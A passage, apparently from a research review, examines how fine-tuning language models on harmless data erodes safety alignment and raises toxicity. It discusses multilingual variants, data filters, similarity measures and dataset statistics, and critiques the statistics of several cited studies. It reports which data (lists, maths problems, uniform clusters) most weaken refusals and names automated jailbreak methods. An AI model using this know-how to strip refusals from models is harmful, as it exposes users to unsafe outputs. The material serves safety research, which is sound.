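| Phi-3.5-mini, aligned | 6.8% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Italian variant (Phi-3.5-mini-ITA) | 8.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Japanese variant (Borea-Jp) | 6.1% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

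Two variants became more toxic on the severe prompts and two became less toxic. In the Bayesian analysis, the German and Chinese variants differed credibly from the original on these prompts, in opposite directions, but neither differed credibly over all the prompts.

The plain counts are less clear for the German variant, which produced 15 fewer toxic continuations per 1,000 severe prompts than Phi-3.5-mini, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. The Chinese variant produced 30 more, or about 2.4 standard errors. The Italian and Japanese variants both differed from Phi-3.5-mini by about one standard error or less. Only the Chinese difference is much larger than the choice of prompts would explain, and a difference that large is more likely to appear by chance among four comparisons than in a single one.

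These results don't suggest that non-English data raise toxicity more than English data do. Fine-tuning the same two models on Dolly, an English dataset, raised their toxicity rates on severe prompts to 11.9% and 11.1%, higher than in any of the four variants. However, all the prompts were in English, so the experiment can't show whether the Chinese variant became more toxic in Chinese.

### Unknown recipes

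The difference between the German and Chinese variants can't be attributed to language, because their developers trained them differently. VAGO solutions trained *Llama-3.1-SauerkrautLM-8b-Instruct* on a mixture of German and English data, targeting 25% of the layers. For the Chinese variant, *Llama3.1 8B Chinese Chat* (shenzhi-wang, 2024) describes a dataset of more than 100,000 preference pairs and claims particular gains in role-play, maths and function calling (the use of external software). The model's repository tags include English and ORPO, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers.

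Any of these differences could have affected toxicity. Role-play data could itself contribute to it, and a preference dataset may favour blunt or polite answers in any language. Training fewer layers could also have preserved more of the original model's behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues lacked complete information about the data or methods behind any of the variants, and they present the results as evidence that toxicity is hard to predict, not as a comparison of languages.

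The analysis did show that users receive such changes without notice. People downloaded the Chinese variant about 41,000 times in the month before the analysis, and none of the community models had a published safety evaluation.

A fair comparison would require training Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples in English, German and Chinese, then measuring toxicity in all three languages. The nine translated datasets from the 2026 study are public, so most of the training material already exists.

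### Detoxification crosses languages

Reducing a model's toxicity in English also reduces it in other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) applied DPO to several multilingual models, using 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. It then tested the models on about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages, with 25 continuations per prompt.

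The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages, fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya-23 8B. The smaller reductions in the larger models may be due to the training method, since the researchers trained all the weights of mGPT but used a memory-saving form of LoRA for the larger models.

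Li, Yong and Bach's explanation is that different languages share the same toxic neurons. They found 36 neurons in mGPT that were active on toxic prompts and promoted toxic words, often in several languages at once. Turning these neurons down by hand reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English data also made them less active in every language.

This shows that the neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO works mainly through them. Later work on English models found that such neurons accounted for at most about a quarter of DPO's effect.

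The benefit also varied by language, with toxicity in mGPT falling most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. It fell more in languages where the model represented sentences and their English translations more similarly (correlation 0.73). *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that a language's share of the pre-training data was a better predictor than this similarity, and advises caution about relying on transfer for either bias or toxicity. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds that English safety norms can miss expressions that are offensive in one culture and neutral in another.

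### Whether the loss crosses languages too

If alignment suppresses neurons that many languages share, fine-tuning on harmless data in one language could reactivate those neurons and raise toxicity in all of those languages. The rise should then be largest in the languages where English detoxification reduced toxicity most. Toxicity would rise less in Hindi and Korean, where detoxification had less effect, but the model's outputs in these languages might still end up more toxic than its Spanish outputs because they were more toxic before fine-tuning.

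Alternatively, training on Portuguese might mostly change how a model handles Portuguese. Toxicity in English would then stay low, and an English test would miss the rebound in Portuguese.

No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions for toxicity. For refusals, *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) showed that deliberately harmful training in one language also weakens safety in others. The results for harmless data are less uniform. Training in each of nine languages made Llama-3.2-3B more compliant in English, but only three of the eight non-English languages made it more compliant in the training language itself. Gemma-3-4B became much more compliant in the training languages but usually less compliant in English. Both patterns are hard to reconcile with a single safety mechanism that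 weakens equally in every language.

Refusals may also be a poor guide to toxicity in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach cite several studies in which safety training against malicious instructions transferred poorly across languages, and contrast this with the strong transfer of detoxification. One conjecture is that if toxicity depends more than refusal does on parts of the model shared across languages, a rebound in toxicity might spread between languages more readily than a loss of refusals.

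Fine-tuning a model on a language it doesn't know may be a separate risk. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that fine-tuning on new or even invented languages can weaken safety when all the data are benign. A newly invented language has no web text for the model to have learned from, so the damage in that case must come from something other than the revival of old text in that language.

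One possible protection is model merging, which combines the weights of an adapted model with those of another model. *BYOL* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little online text, reports that merging helps preserve the bias and toxicity behaviour learned in English, but states that it is unlikely to guarantee safety in the new language.

The missing experiment could start with a model that English DPO has detoxified. Researchers would fine-tune it on harmless Portuguese, and separately on the same examples in English, then test both versions in all 17 languages. They would also need a replacement for Perspective API, which Li, Yong and Bach used.

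### Filtering multilingual data

Some harmless examples in a multilingual dataset do more damage than others, and a model's activations can help to identify them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, built a filter called MMSafe to do this. Earlier filters used a single layer that strongly affects refusals, but the most important layers varied by language. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 mattered in many languages, layers 12 to 14 particularly in Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 in Dutch.

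To find these layers, the researchers slightly strengthened and then slightly weakened the output of one layer at a time, and counted each time how many of 2,000 harmful requests in each of 18 languages still received a safe response. A layer is sensitive if the two counts differ widely. They chose the layer that was most sensitive across all languages, plus a few others for each language.

MMSafe then compares each training example *x* with reference examples of safe and unsafe answers. At layer ℓ, its score is

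$$s_\ell(x) = \cos(r_\ell(x), c_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r_\ell(x), c_\ell^{\text{safe}})$$

where *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*) is the average activation over the answer's tokens and each *c* is the average for the safe or unsafe reference examples. The final score adds the shared layer's score to the average for the language-specific layers. A high score means that the example looks more like an unsafe answer than a safe one.

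Li, Song and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on the lowest-scoring 20% of two datasets. One, Aya, contains 204,000 ordinary instructions and answers in 65 languages. The other is the part of Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-Guard-v3 labelled safe, with over 200,000 examples in 12 languages. On average, selecting data with MMSafe led to 60.7% fewer harmful responses than selecting it at random, while the best single-layer filter led to 54.7% fewer.

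The average combines very different results for the datasets. Averaging the published ratios separately for each dataset gives a reduction of about 82% for Nemotron but only 39% for Aya, and the Aya data is much closer to what developers normally use. MMSafe was also no better than the single-layer filter on Llama-3.1-8B.

A second test supports the ranking. All four models gave substantially more unsafe responses after training on the highest-scoring fifth of Aya than on the lowest-scoring fifth. Most toxicity filters would probably not remove the high-scoring examples, which often described disasters, crime or violence in fictional or open-ended scenarios, or contained alarming words in a harmless context.

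This is evidence about content within a multilingual dataset, not about the effect of language. The selected examples may contain a different mix of languages from a random sample. The final score has only the shared-layer term for Aya languages outside the 18 that the researchers analysed. Scores for the 18 have two terms and are likely to vary more, so a single ranking of the whole dataset could put too many examples from those languages at both ends.

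MMSafe also predicts harmful responses, but nobody seems to have tested whether its low-scoring examples prevent a rise in toxicity or bias. To adapt it for toxicity, researchers could replace the reference answers with abusive and civil replies in each language. Translating English insults would not be enough, because some of the abuse that matters in a language has no English equivalent.

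## Similarity to alignment data and to harmful examples

In the main experiment on this question, fine-tuning eroded safety more when the new data resembled the alignment data, contrary to a common guess. However, the effect was small, and much of the difference existed before fine-tuning began. Similarity to harmful examples has predicted damage better, at least in Llama-2, and the search for data similar to them showed that numbered lists and maths problems can be surprisingly harmful. All this evidence concerns compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity or bias.

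### Forgetting through lack of rehearsal

The guess assumes that a model keeps a skill only while training continues to reward it. Alignment training rewards refusals. Later training on a set of recipes can alter the weights behind those refusals without raising the training loss, because the recipes contain no refusals. Data that resemble the alignment data should train some of the same behaviour and so protect it.

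The effect of a single training step makes this more precise. If a model takes one small step on example *x* with learning rate η, its loss on the safety examples changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g(x), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

where *g*(*x*) and *g*<sub>safe</sub> are the gradients of the loss on *x* and on the safety examples. If the inner product is positive, the step also strengthens refusals, which is rehearsal. If it is negative, the step weakens them. But data that have nothing to do with safety should give an inner product near zero and leave refusals alone, so a lack of rehearsal can't explain the damage by itself. Something must also push against the old behaviour.

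Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an account of how harmless data could do this. They accept that the first updates are nearly perpendicular to the few directions in the weights that alignment depends on. But they argue that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the model's path into those directions. Under their assumptions, the loss of alignment early in training grows at least in proportion to

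$$\lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

where *t* is training time, λ is how sharply alignment suffers along the sensitive directions, and γ is how strongly the new task bends the path towards them. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. The important property of the data is then γ, which need not follow any visible resemblance, and Springer and colleagues say that data overlap can't fully explain why superficially similar tasks affect safety so differently. Their basic derivation assumes that the aligned model starts out optimal at every alignment skill, although they say weaker conditions are enough.

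The evidence that mixing safety data into fine-tuning helps is stronger than the evidence that using data unlike the original alignment data does harm. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, as described earlier. *GR-SAP* (2026) has the model regenerate safety data for use during fine-tuning, which suits developers who can't obtain the original alignment data. The process takes about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that models complied with harmful requests steadily more often as they trained for more epochs, though the increase was milder with maths and code than with harmful data. Gradual forgetting would produce that pattern, but so would many other mechanisms.

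It is also unclear what the model forgets. *DataShield* reports that the model's internal harmfulness scores for harmful requests rose after benign fine-tuning. These scores would be expected to fall if the model were losing its ability to recognize which requests are harmful.

### Building the alignment data from scratch

Developers rarely publish their alignment data, so outsiders can't measure how similar a new dataset is to it. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, avoided this problem by aligning models themselves. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 UltraChat conversations mixed with safety examples, which paired harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, with refusals from Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

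To measure similarity, they used a chat model without safety training and recorded its final-layer activations at the last token of each answer. Each safety example *z* then received its average cosine similarity to the examples in the later fine-tuning task *D*:

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z' \in D}\cos\big(f(z), f(z')\big)$$

where *f* is the activation. They ranked the 7,774 safety examples by this score and aligned separate models on the most similar, the least similar and a random selection, using either 1,000 or 5,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each model for three epochs on Alpaca or on SAMSum's 16,000 chat summaries.

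The harmfulness score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model judged unsafe. In the defended runs below, Hsiung and colleagues used a method called SafeInstr to mix in safety examples equal to 3% of the fine-tuning data.

| Safety examples used for alignment | Before | After Alpaca | Alpaca, defended | After SAMSum | SAMSum, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.33 | 55.33 | 31.67 | 55.67 | 17.67 |
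| 1,000 most similar | 21.67 | 48.33 | 32.67 | 55.00 | 7.33 |
| 1,000 random | 21.67 | 56.33 | 30.67 | 48.67 | 6.33 |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.33 | 45.33 | 29.00 | 47.67 | 3.67 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.00 | 44.67 | 27.67 | 39.00 | 4.33 |
| 5,000 random | 6.67 | 41.33 | 23.00 | 36.67 | 3.33 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.67 | 39.67 | 17.33 | 35.67 | 2.00 |
| All 7,774 | 3.33 | 32.33 | 21.67 | 29.67 | 2.67 |

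With 5,000 safety examples, harmfulness after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 44.67% for the most similar set, 41.33% for the random set and 39.67% for the least similar set. This order is the opposite of the common guess, but the gap between the most and least similar sets is only 5 points. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 10.33 points. For this model, a gap of that size appears only with the defence added (27.67% against 17.33%).

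With 1,000 examples, the order does not hold. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model aligned on the random set did worst, at 56.33%, about the same as with no safety data. After fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, the model aligned on the 5,000 least similar examples did worst of the three 5,000-example models (69.67%, against 67.00% for the most similar), although Hsiung and colleagues describe the advantage of low similarity as consistent.

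The sets of 5,000 also give only a rough comparison because they overlap. They were drawn from 7,774 examples, so the "most similar" and "least similar" sets share at least 2,226 examples, or about 45% of each set. The sets of 1,000 don't overlap, yet the gap between them was smaller than for the sets of 5,000 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, at 3 points. It was larger after fine-tuning on SAMSum, at 7 points.

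### Gaps that existed before fine-tuning

Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-13B and two Gemma-2 models. Each figure below is the harmfulness of the model aligned on the most similar data minus that of the model aligned on the least similar data, without a defence:

| Model | Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
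| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The model aligned on similar data was more harmful in all 16 comparisons after fine-tuning, by 6.6 points on average, and chance would rarely produce such a consistent direction. However, in three of the four models it was already more harmful before fine-tuning. Subtracting the starting gap leaves an average difference of only 2.2 points in the rise itself, and the gap widened in just 10 of the 16 cases. (The starting scores are averages over models prepared for four different tasks, so this is approximate.)

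Hsiung and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs. Another team trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the full Alpaca dataset five times and found a standard deviation of 9.2 points in harmful compliance. If Hsiung and colleagues' runs varied as much, the average of 16 gaps would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. A gap of 6.6 points would then be barely distinguishable from chance, and a difference of 2.2 points would be too small to distinguish.

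The starting gaps suggest another explanation. The safety examples most similar to Alpaca or SAMSum may simply be poorer safety data, perhaps because they cover fewer kinds of harm. To check this, researchers could take the model aligned on examples similar to Alpaca and fine-tune it on SAMSum. If it still lost more safety than the others, the cause would be the safety examples themselves rather than their similarity to the new task.

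The experiment by Hsiung and colleagues varied the alignment data and kept the fine-tuning data the same, whereas a developer trying to predict harm usually has a fixed model and several possible datasets. They suggest that companies offering fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the alignment data of several models and pick a model with low similarity. Their experiment supports this only weakly if the real effect is a couple of points.

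### The amount of safety data

The number of safety examples mattered more than their similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B aligned on all 7,774 examples had a harmfulness score of 32.33%, lower than with any subset. The full set also beat every subset in five of the other seven pairings of model and task. It combines the 5,000 least similar examples, which gave a score of 39.67% on their own after Alpaca, with the 2,774 most similar ones, so discarding the similar examples would probably make a model less safe.

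Safety examples also help when they are mixed into the fine-tuning data. The 3% mixture cut harmfulness by 11 to 26 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and by 27 to 48 points after fine-tuning on SAMSum, which strongly supports rehearsal. With this mixture, the 5,000 least similar examples did slightly better than the full set, so the full set isn't always better.

Hsiung and colleagues' result is compatible with rehearsal, because fine-tuning data can resemble the alignment data without teaching the same behavior. For example, a harmless question about household chemicals may look much like a harmful one, but its answer gives helpful advice instead of refusing. Training on that answer could make the model less likely to refuse similar questions, whereas training on another refusal would make it more likely to refuse them.

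### Closeness to harmful examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) introduced the idea of ranking harmless data by its resemblance to harmful data in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They compared each example in a harmless dataset with a small set of harmful questions and answers, using either the model's activations or its gradients. The reason for using gradients follows from the formula above, with harmful examples in place of safe ones. If an ordinary example and a harmful one push the weights in similar directions, training on the ordinary one also makes the harmful answer more probable.

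He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that received a fully harmful answer, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Before fine-tuning, this percentage was 0%.

| Source of the 100 examples | Random | Closest by activations | Closest by gradients | Furthest by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.0 (8.6) | 71.0 (2.0) | 66.5 (5.5) | 3.8 (1.3) |
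| Dolly | 8.2 (5.0) | 31.8 (6.0) | 53.3 (17.4) | 17.5 (12.0) |
| GSM8K | 41.0 (17.5) | 18.3 | 53.4 (4.0) | 19.4 (16.0) |

Changing which Alpaca examples were used raised harmful compliance from about 4% to about 70%. A hundred openly harmful examples produced 65.8%, so some selections of harmless data did as much damage as harmful data. Curation clearly makes a large difference over a short run. Springer and colleagues claim that better curation can't fix fragile alignment, which may be true in the long run.

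The activation ranking failed on GSM8K's maths problems. Fine-tuning on the examples closest to harmful data led to 18.3% harmful compliance, while fine-tuning on the furthest led to 47.3%. He et al. think this is because activations don't show how an example will change the weights.

Gradient closeness to harmful examples also failed to predict harm at first. Fine-tuning on the closest Dolly examples produced 4.9% harmful compliance, while the furthest produced 47.9%, the opposite of the expected order. The ranking worked only after He and colleagues also accounted for distance from refusals of the same harmful requests, as the gradient columns in the table do. Examples whose gradients were unlike those of the safe responses therefore did more damage, which fits the rehearsal idea but is in tension with Hsiung and colleagues' finding.

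The damaging examples also made other models less safe, but the effect was weaker outside the Llama-2 family. With the Alpaca examples chosen by activations, harmful compliance was 57.0% in Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.9% for random examples, and 49.3% in Gemma-7B, compared with 34.2% for random examples.

More recent work supports the use of gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that insecure code was closer than matched secure code to the harmful answers that models give after training on insecure code. At best, its score ranked the insecure example higher in 86.5% of random pairs of one insecure and one secure example. Because the two kinds of code were closely matched, the score must have picked up more than subject or layout.

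### Lists and mathematics

When He and colleagues read through the most damaging examples, they found many lists and maths questions. The Alpaca examples closest to harmful data by activations were all lists, including tips for staying positive and ways to save money. To test whether the format itself was dangerous, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples of several kinds:

| Training examples | Harmful compliance |
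|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Random lists | 39.4% (7.0) |
| Random maths | 56.3% (10.0) |
| Random examples with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% (5.4) |

The last row is the most informative because He and colleagues changed only the layout of the answers, for instance by putting "1." at the start, and harmful compliance rose more than fourfold. No toxicity filter or check of the subject matter would have told the two versions apart.

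He and colleagues suggest that the first few tokens may explain this. If alignment mainly teaches a model to begin its answer to a harmful request with something like "I'm sorry", a model fine-tuned to begin with "1." may skip the refusal and continue the list. Fine-tuning on answers that begin with a calculation could have a similar effect.

Gradient similarity fits this explanation only roughly. The average cosine similarity to harmful data was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random examples. As expected, the values for lists and GSM8K were positive, but the two did about equal damage (39.4% and 41.0%) even though lists were more similar to harmful data.

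The danger of maths data also seems to depend on the model and the training. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four newer models on GSM8K with LoRA, harmful answers hardly rose in any of them. In contrast, He and colleagues updated all the weights of an older model on 100 examples in batches of 20, and found much less damage with batches of 50. The 41% figure therefore doesn't show that maths data are generally dangerous.

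### Uniform data and unusual data

Hsiung and colleagues found damaging data without using harmful reference examples. They sorted Alpaca's examples into 20 clusters by their activations, and each cluster corresponded to a question format. Training on 100 examples from a cluster of lists damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat more than training on the 100 examples closest to harmful data, by a reported 15.7%. In Dolly, a cluster of mostly short classification answers, such as sorting performers into DJs and singers, was worse by 16.3%.

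Their explanation is that uniform data make the model overfit. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of uniformity from that of format, because they chose a cluster of lists, and training on lists is harmful even when the lists are picked at random. Training on an equally uniform cluster in another format, such as single-paragraph explanations, would show whether uniformity is harmful by itself.

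*Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding that seems to conflict with this one, that fine-tuning on the 100 most unusual examples in a harmless dataset made several models much more harmful. Both findings could be true, since examples can be unusual for their dataset and still resemble each other. For example, a hundred one-word answers would be outliers in a dataset of mostly longer answers.

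Some of the risk depends on the model rather than the data. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which check text for safety, on harmless data. The damage was worst where the model's safety information was concentrated in a few directions. In one case, 77% of the change in activations fell within those directions, and refusals dropped by 85 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the same dataset could evidently be safe for one model and badly damage another.

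### Are the two similarities the same?

Hsiung and colleagues propose that some harmless examples are damaging because they resemble the alignment data. This is plausible because safety examples and harmful examples largely share their prompts. For instance, BeaverTails includes a request for insults about Arabs, and only the response determines whether the prompt and response together make a safety example or a harmful one.

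Simple algebra shows when the two similarities would agree. Let *h* be the average vector (of activations or gradients) for harmful answers and *s* the average for refusals of the same prompts. Split them into a shared part, *t* = (*h* + *s*)/2, and a difference, *c* = (*h* − *s*)/2. For any training example with vector *x*,

$$\langle x, h\rangle = \langle x, t\rangle + \langle x, c\rangle, \qquad \langle x, s\rangle = \langle x, t\rangle - \langle x, c\rangle$$

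The first term reflects what harmful answers and refusals have in common, such as their subject, and the second reflects the contrast between complying and refusing. If examples differ mainly in the first term, the two similarities rise and fall together, so data close to the alignment data are also close to harmful data. If they differ mainly in the second, the similarities move in opposite directions.

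The gradient results from He and colleagues suggest that the second term predicts the damage. Closeness to harmful answers alone, which includes the shared part, ranked the data badly. Subtracting closeness to refusals cancels the shared part and leaves 2⟨*x*, *c*⟩, and this ranking worked. Hsiung and colleagues used activations at the end of the answer, which may mostly capture subject and format, so their similarity could be measuring the first term. They didn't check whether the Alpaca examples closest to harmful data are also closest to the safety data, which would be the simplest test of their proposal.

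*Safety Offset Learning* examines fine-tuning on harmless prompts that the aligned model at first refuses, paired with harmless answers. These prompts resemble the alignment data in that the model refuses them, but training teaches it to comply. The paper investigates when this new compliance spreads to harmful requests.

Similarity may also have more than two parts. Roh and Houmansadr point out in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* that a recording can sound similar to harmful content even when its words are harmless.

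### Toxicity and bias

None of these studies measured whether similarity predicts toxic or stereotyped output. Hsiung et al. mention fairness only as a possible extension of their method. He et al. used hate speech as the harmful reference in one experiment, but they still measured compliance with harmful requests of all kinds. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples closest to the hate speech led to 40.2% compliance, compared with 11.1% for the furthest.

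The examples this search selected are a reason to doubt that it would predict toxicity. Of the 100 Alpaca examples closest to hate speech, 32 were maths or unit-conversion questions, such as the sum of 2 and 6. Their answers presumably resemble hateful ones in responding directly, without a refusal or a warning, so the search is probably detecting compliance and not abuse.

The effect of list format may not carry over to toxicity either, because continuations of RealToxicityPrompts don't usually open with a refusal that "1." could replace. Fine-tuning on maths problems, which always have a definite answer, could still raise bias scores on ambiguous BBQ questions by making a model answer "unknown" less often. Both predictions are conjecture.

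Hsiung and colleagues' models are unusually well suited to a direct test because the alignment data are known and the base model is available. Researchers could measure toxicity and bias in the base model, after alignment, and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which would also show whether toxicity returns to the base model's rate. They could then replace the refusals of ethnic insults in the safety data with the same number of refusals about fraud or drugs. If toxicity rebounded further while compliance with harmful requests stayed the same, the subject of the alignment data would matter in a way that an overall similarity score can't detect.

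## Dataset statistics and model-internal scores as predictors

No published work seems to show that a score calculated before fine-tuning predicts how much toxicity or bias will return after training on harmless data. Simple text statistics, such as answer length, are mostly useful for separating harmful datasets from harmless ones. Scores from a model's activations or weights are more promising. The best of them ranks harmless examples fairly well by how much they increase compliance with harmful requests, rather than toxicity or bias.

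### Thirteen statistics and six datasets

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues looked for dataset features that predict how easily an attacker can bypass a model's refusals after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on six datasets and stopped each run when the training loss reached 1.3. Two of the datasets, LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful, pair harmful requests with answers that comply. The other four are Alpaca and three small collections on electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity.

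They then attacked each model with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, three automated methods that search for wording that gets a harmful request past the model's safety training. The table gives the percentage of 80 requests that succeeded:

| Training data | Examples | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 13.8 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 18.8 |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 15.0 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
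| Alpaca | 52,002 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 20.4 |
| Law | 500 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| LAT-Harmful | 4,948 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| CB-Harmful | 4,994 | 56.3 | 70.0 | 58.8 | 61.7 |

The harmless datasets made very little difference. Across all three attacks (240 attempts per model), the engineering data added 3 successes, Alpaca 4, and the legal and cybersecurity data 7 each. Some of these added successes had little to do with danger. For example, under GCG, the legal data raised successful copyright requests, such as one for the lyrics of a Coldplay song, from 2 to 5. In Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B, which the researchers tested only with PEZ, no harmless dataset raised attack success by more than 1.2 points.

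For each dataset, Pandey and colleagues calculated the average length, toxicity, sentiment, readability and lexical diversity of the prompts and of the answers, plus three measures of how closely the prompts and answers resemble each other. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. They compared these 13 features with attack success using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Six features had a significant correlation:

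| Feature | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|
| Length of answers | 0.714 |
| Toxicity of prompts | 0.708 |
| Toxicity of answers | 0.701 |
| Lexical diversity of prompts | 0.613 |
| Sentiment of prompts | −0.664 |
| Lexical diversity of answers | −0.714 |

The 2026 conference version of the paper reports the same attack rates and correlations.

### Six datasets counted three times

The paper gives a p-value of 0.00087 for answer length, which is far too small for six datasets. The usual test converts a correlation ρ from *n* observations into

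$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.714 gives *t* = 4.08 with *n* = 18, which reproduces the published p-value, but *t* = 2.04 and a p-value of about 0.11 with *n* = 6. The researchers therefore seem to have counted each dataset three times, once for each attack. Attacking the same fine-tuned model three times doesn't add observations of the data, because the data are the same each time. With six observations, none of the correlations is significant.

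The two harmful datasets alone could have produced all the strongest correlations. If a feature ranks CB-Harmful first and LAT-Harmful second, matching their order by attack success, the correlation is between 0.66 and 0.76 however the feature orders the four harmless datasets. This range is calculated from the published attack rates, counting each dataset three times. The correlations for answer length, prompt toxicity and answer toxicity all fall within it, as does the correlation for the lexical diversity of answers, ignoring its sign. A feature could therefore have a correlation of 0.71 without containing any information about which harmless dataset is riskier.

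Among the harmless datasets, longer answers may even go with lower attack success. The engineering answers are longer on average than the legal ones (65 tokens against 46), yet attack success was lower after training on the engineering set. Alpaca falls between the two on both measures. The differences in attack success amount to a handful of requests, so they don't show that long answers are protective, but they don't support the claim that long answers raise attack success either.

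Length and lexical diversity also measure nearly the same thing. Longer texts repeat more words, which almost automatically lowers their lexical diversity, and the two correlations are equal in size and opposite in sign.

Pandey and colleagues also ran a causal mediation analysis, which is meant to divide a feature's effect into a direct part and a part that acts through changes in the model's activations. They conclude that toxic answers have a direct effect on attack success, but the p-value for that effect is 0.59. The p-values for the six total effects all lie between 0.039 and 0.047, so none would remain significant after correcting for six tests. The analysis also can't separate the effects of toxicity or length from those of harmfulness, because the harmful datasets are the ones with toxic text and long answers.

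*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tested length more fairly, by varying it within one dataset. It sorted examples from Dolly by answer length and trained Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000. Harmful compliance showed no consistent relationship with length. It was lowest, at 1.82%, for the group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens. In the Brain Rot study, by contrast, short tweets did the most damage. But the low figure may not mean that the model still refused harmful requests, because a three-token answer can't give much help with a crime.

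### Toxicity and gender bias in the same models

*Accidental Vulnerability* also includes checks of toxicity and gender bias, which are closer to the question of rebound than attack success is. These are the scores in its appendix:

| Test | Original | Alpaca | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity | LAT-Harmful | CB-Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 53.30 | 54.26 | 52.66 | 53.09 | 52.55 | 43.51 | 57.23 |
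| Winogender | 62.36 | 62.50 | 62.36 | 62.36 | 62.22 | 62.50 | 63.19 |
| Gender co-occurrence | 72.65 | 73.22 | 73.22 | 73.50 | 73.22 | 76.07 | 77.78 |

The co-occurrence test measures how strongly a model associates gendered words with stereotyped ones. The scores are consistent with 940 items in ToxiGen, 720 in Winogender and 351 in the co-occurrence test, so we can express the changes as numbers of items. Training on harmless data changed the ToxiGen score by at most 9 items, the Winogender score by at most 1 and the co-occurrence score by at most 3. Pandey and colleagues reasonably describe these changes as minimal.

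ToxiGen is a doubtful measure of toxic output in this study. The paper describes the score as the tendency to produce toxic content from benign prompts, but a rate of 53% would be implausible for an aligned model. The score looks more like accuracy on a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is hateful, which is how the public test library used in the study normally runs ToxiGen. The harmful datasets also moved the score in opposite directions, so whether a higher or lower score is better, one dataset of openly harmful answers would seem to have improved the model.

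The co-occurrence scores are easier to interpret. The paper doesn't say whether a higher or lower score is worse, but both harmful datasets raised the score by several points, so a higher score probably means more bias. All four harmless datasets also raised it, by 2 or 3 items out of 351. These increases are too small to distinguish from chance, and far too small to test whether any of the 13 features predicts them.

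In the attack results, the "crime" category has 14 requests, two of which ask for abusive language (a vicious insult and an antisemitic reply to a tweet). No harmless dataset raised attack success in this category under any of the three attacks. This is weak evidence about toxicity, because two requests are too few to measure it and all 14 ask for something the model should refuse. In the Dolly experiment, by contrast, ordinary data made the same model clearly more toxic. That experiment's longer training, different data and much more suitable test could all help explain the difference.

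### How a persona vector works

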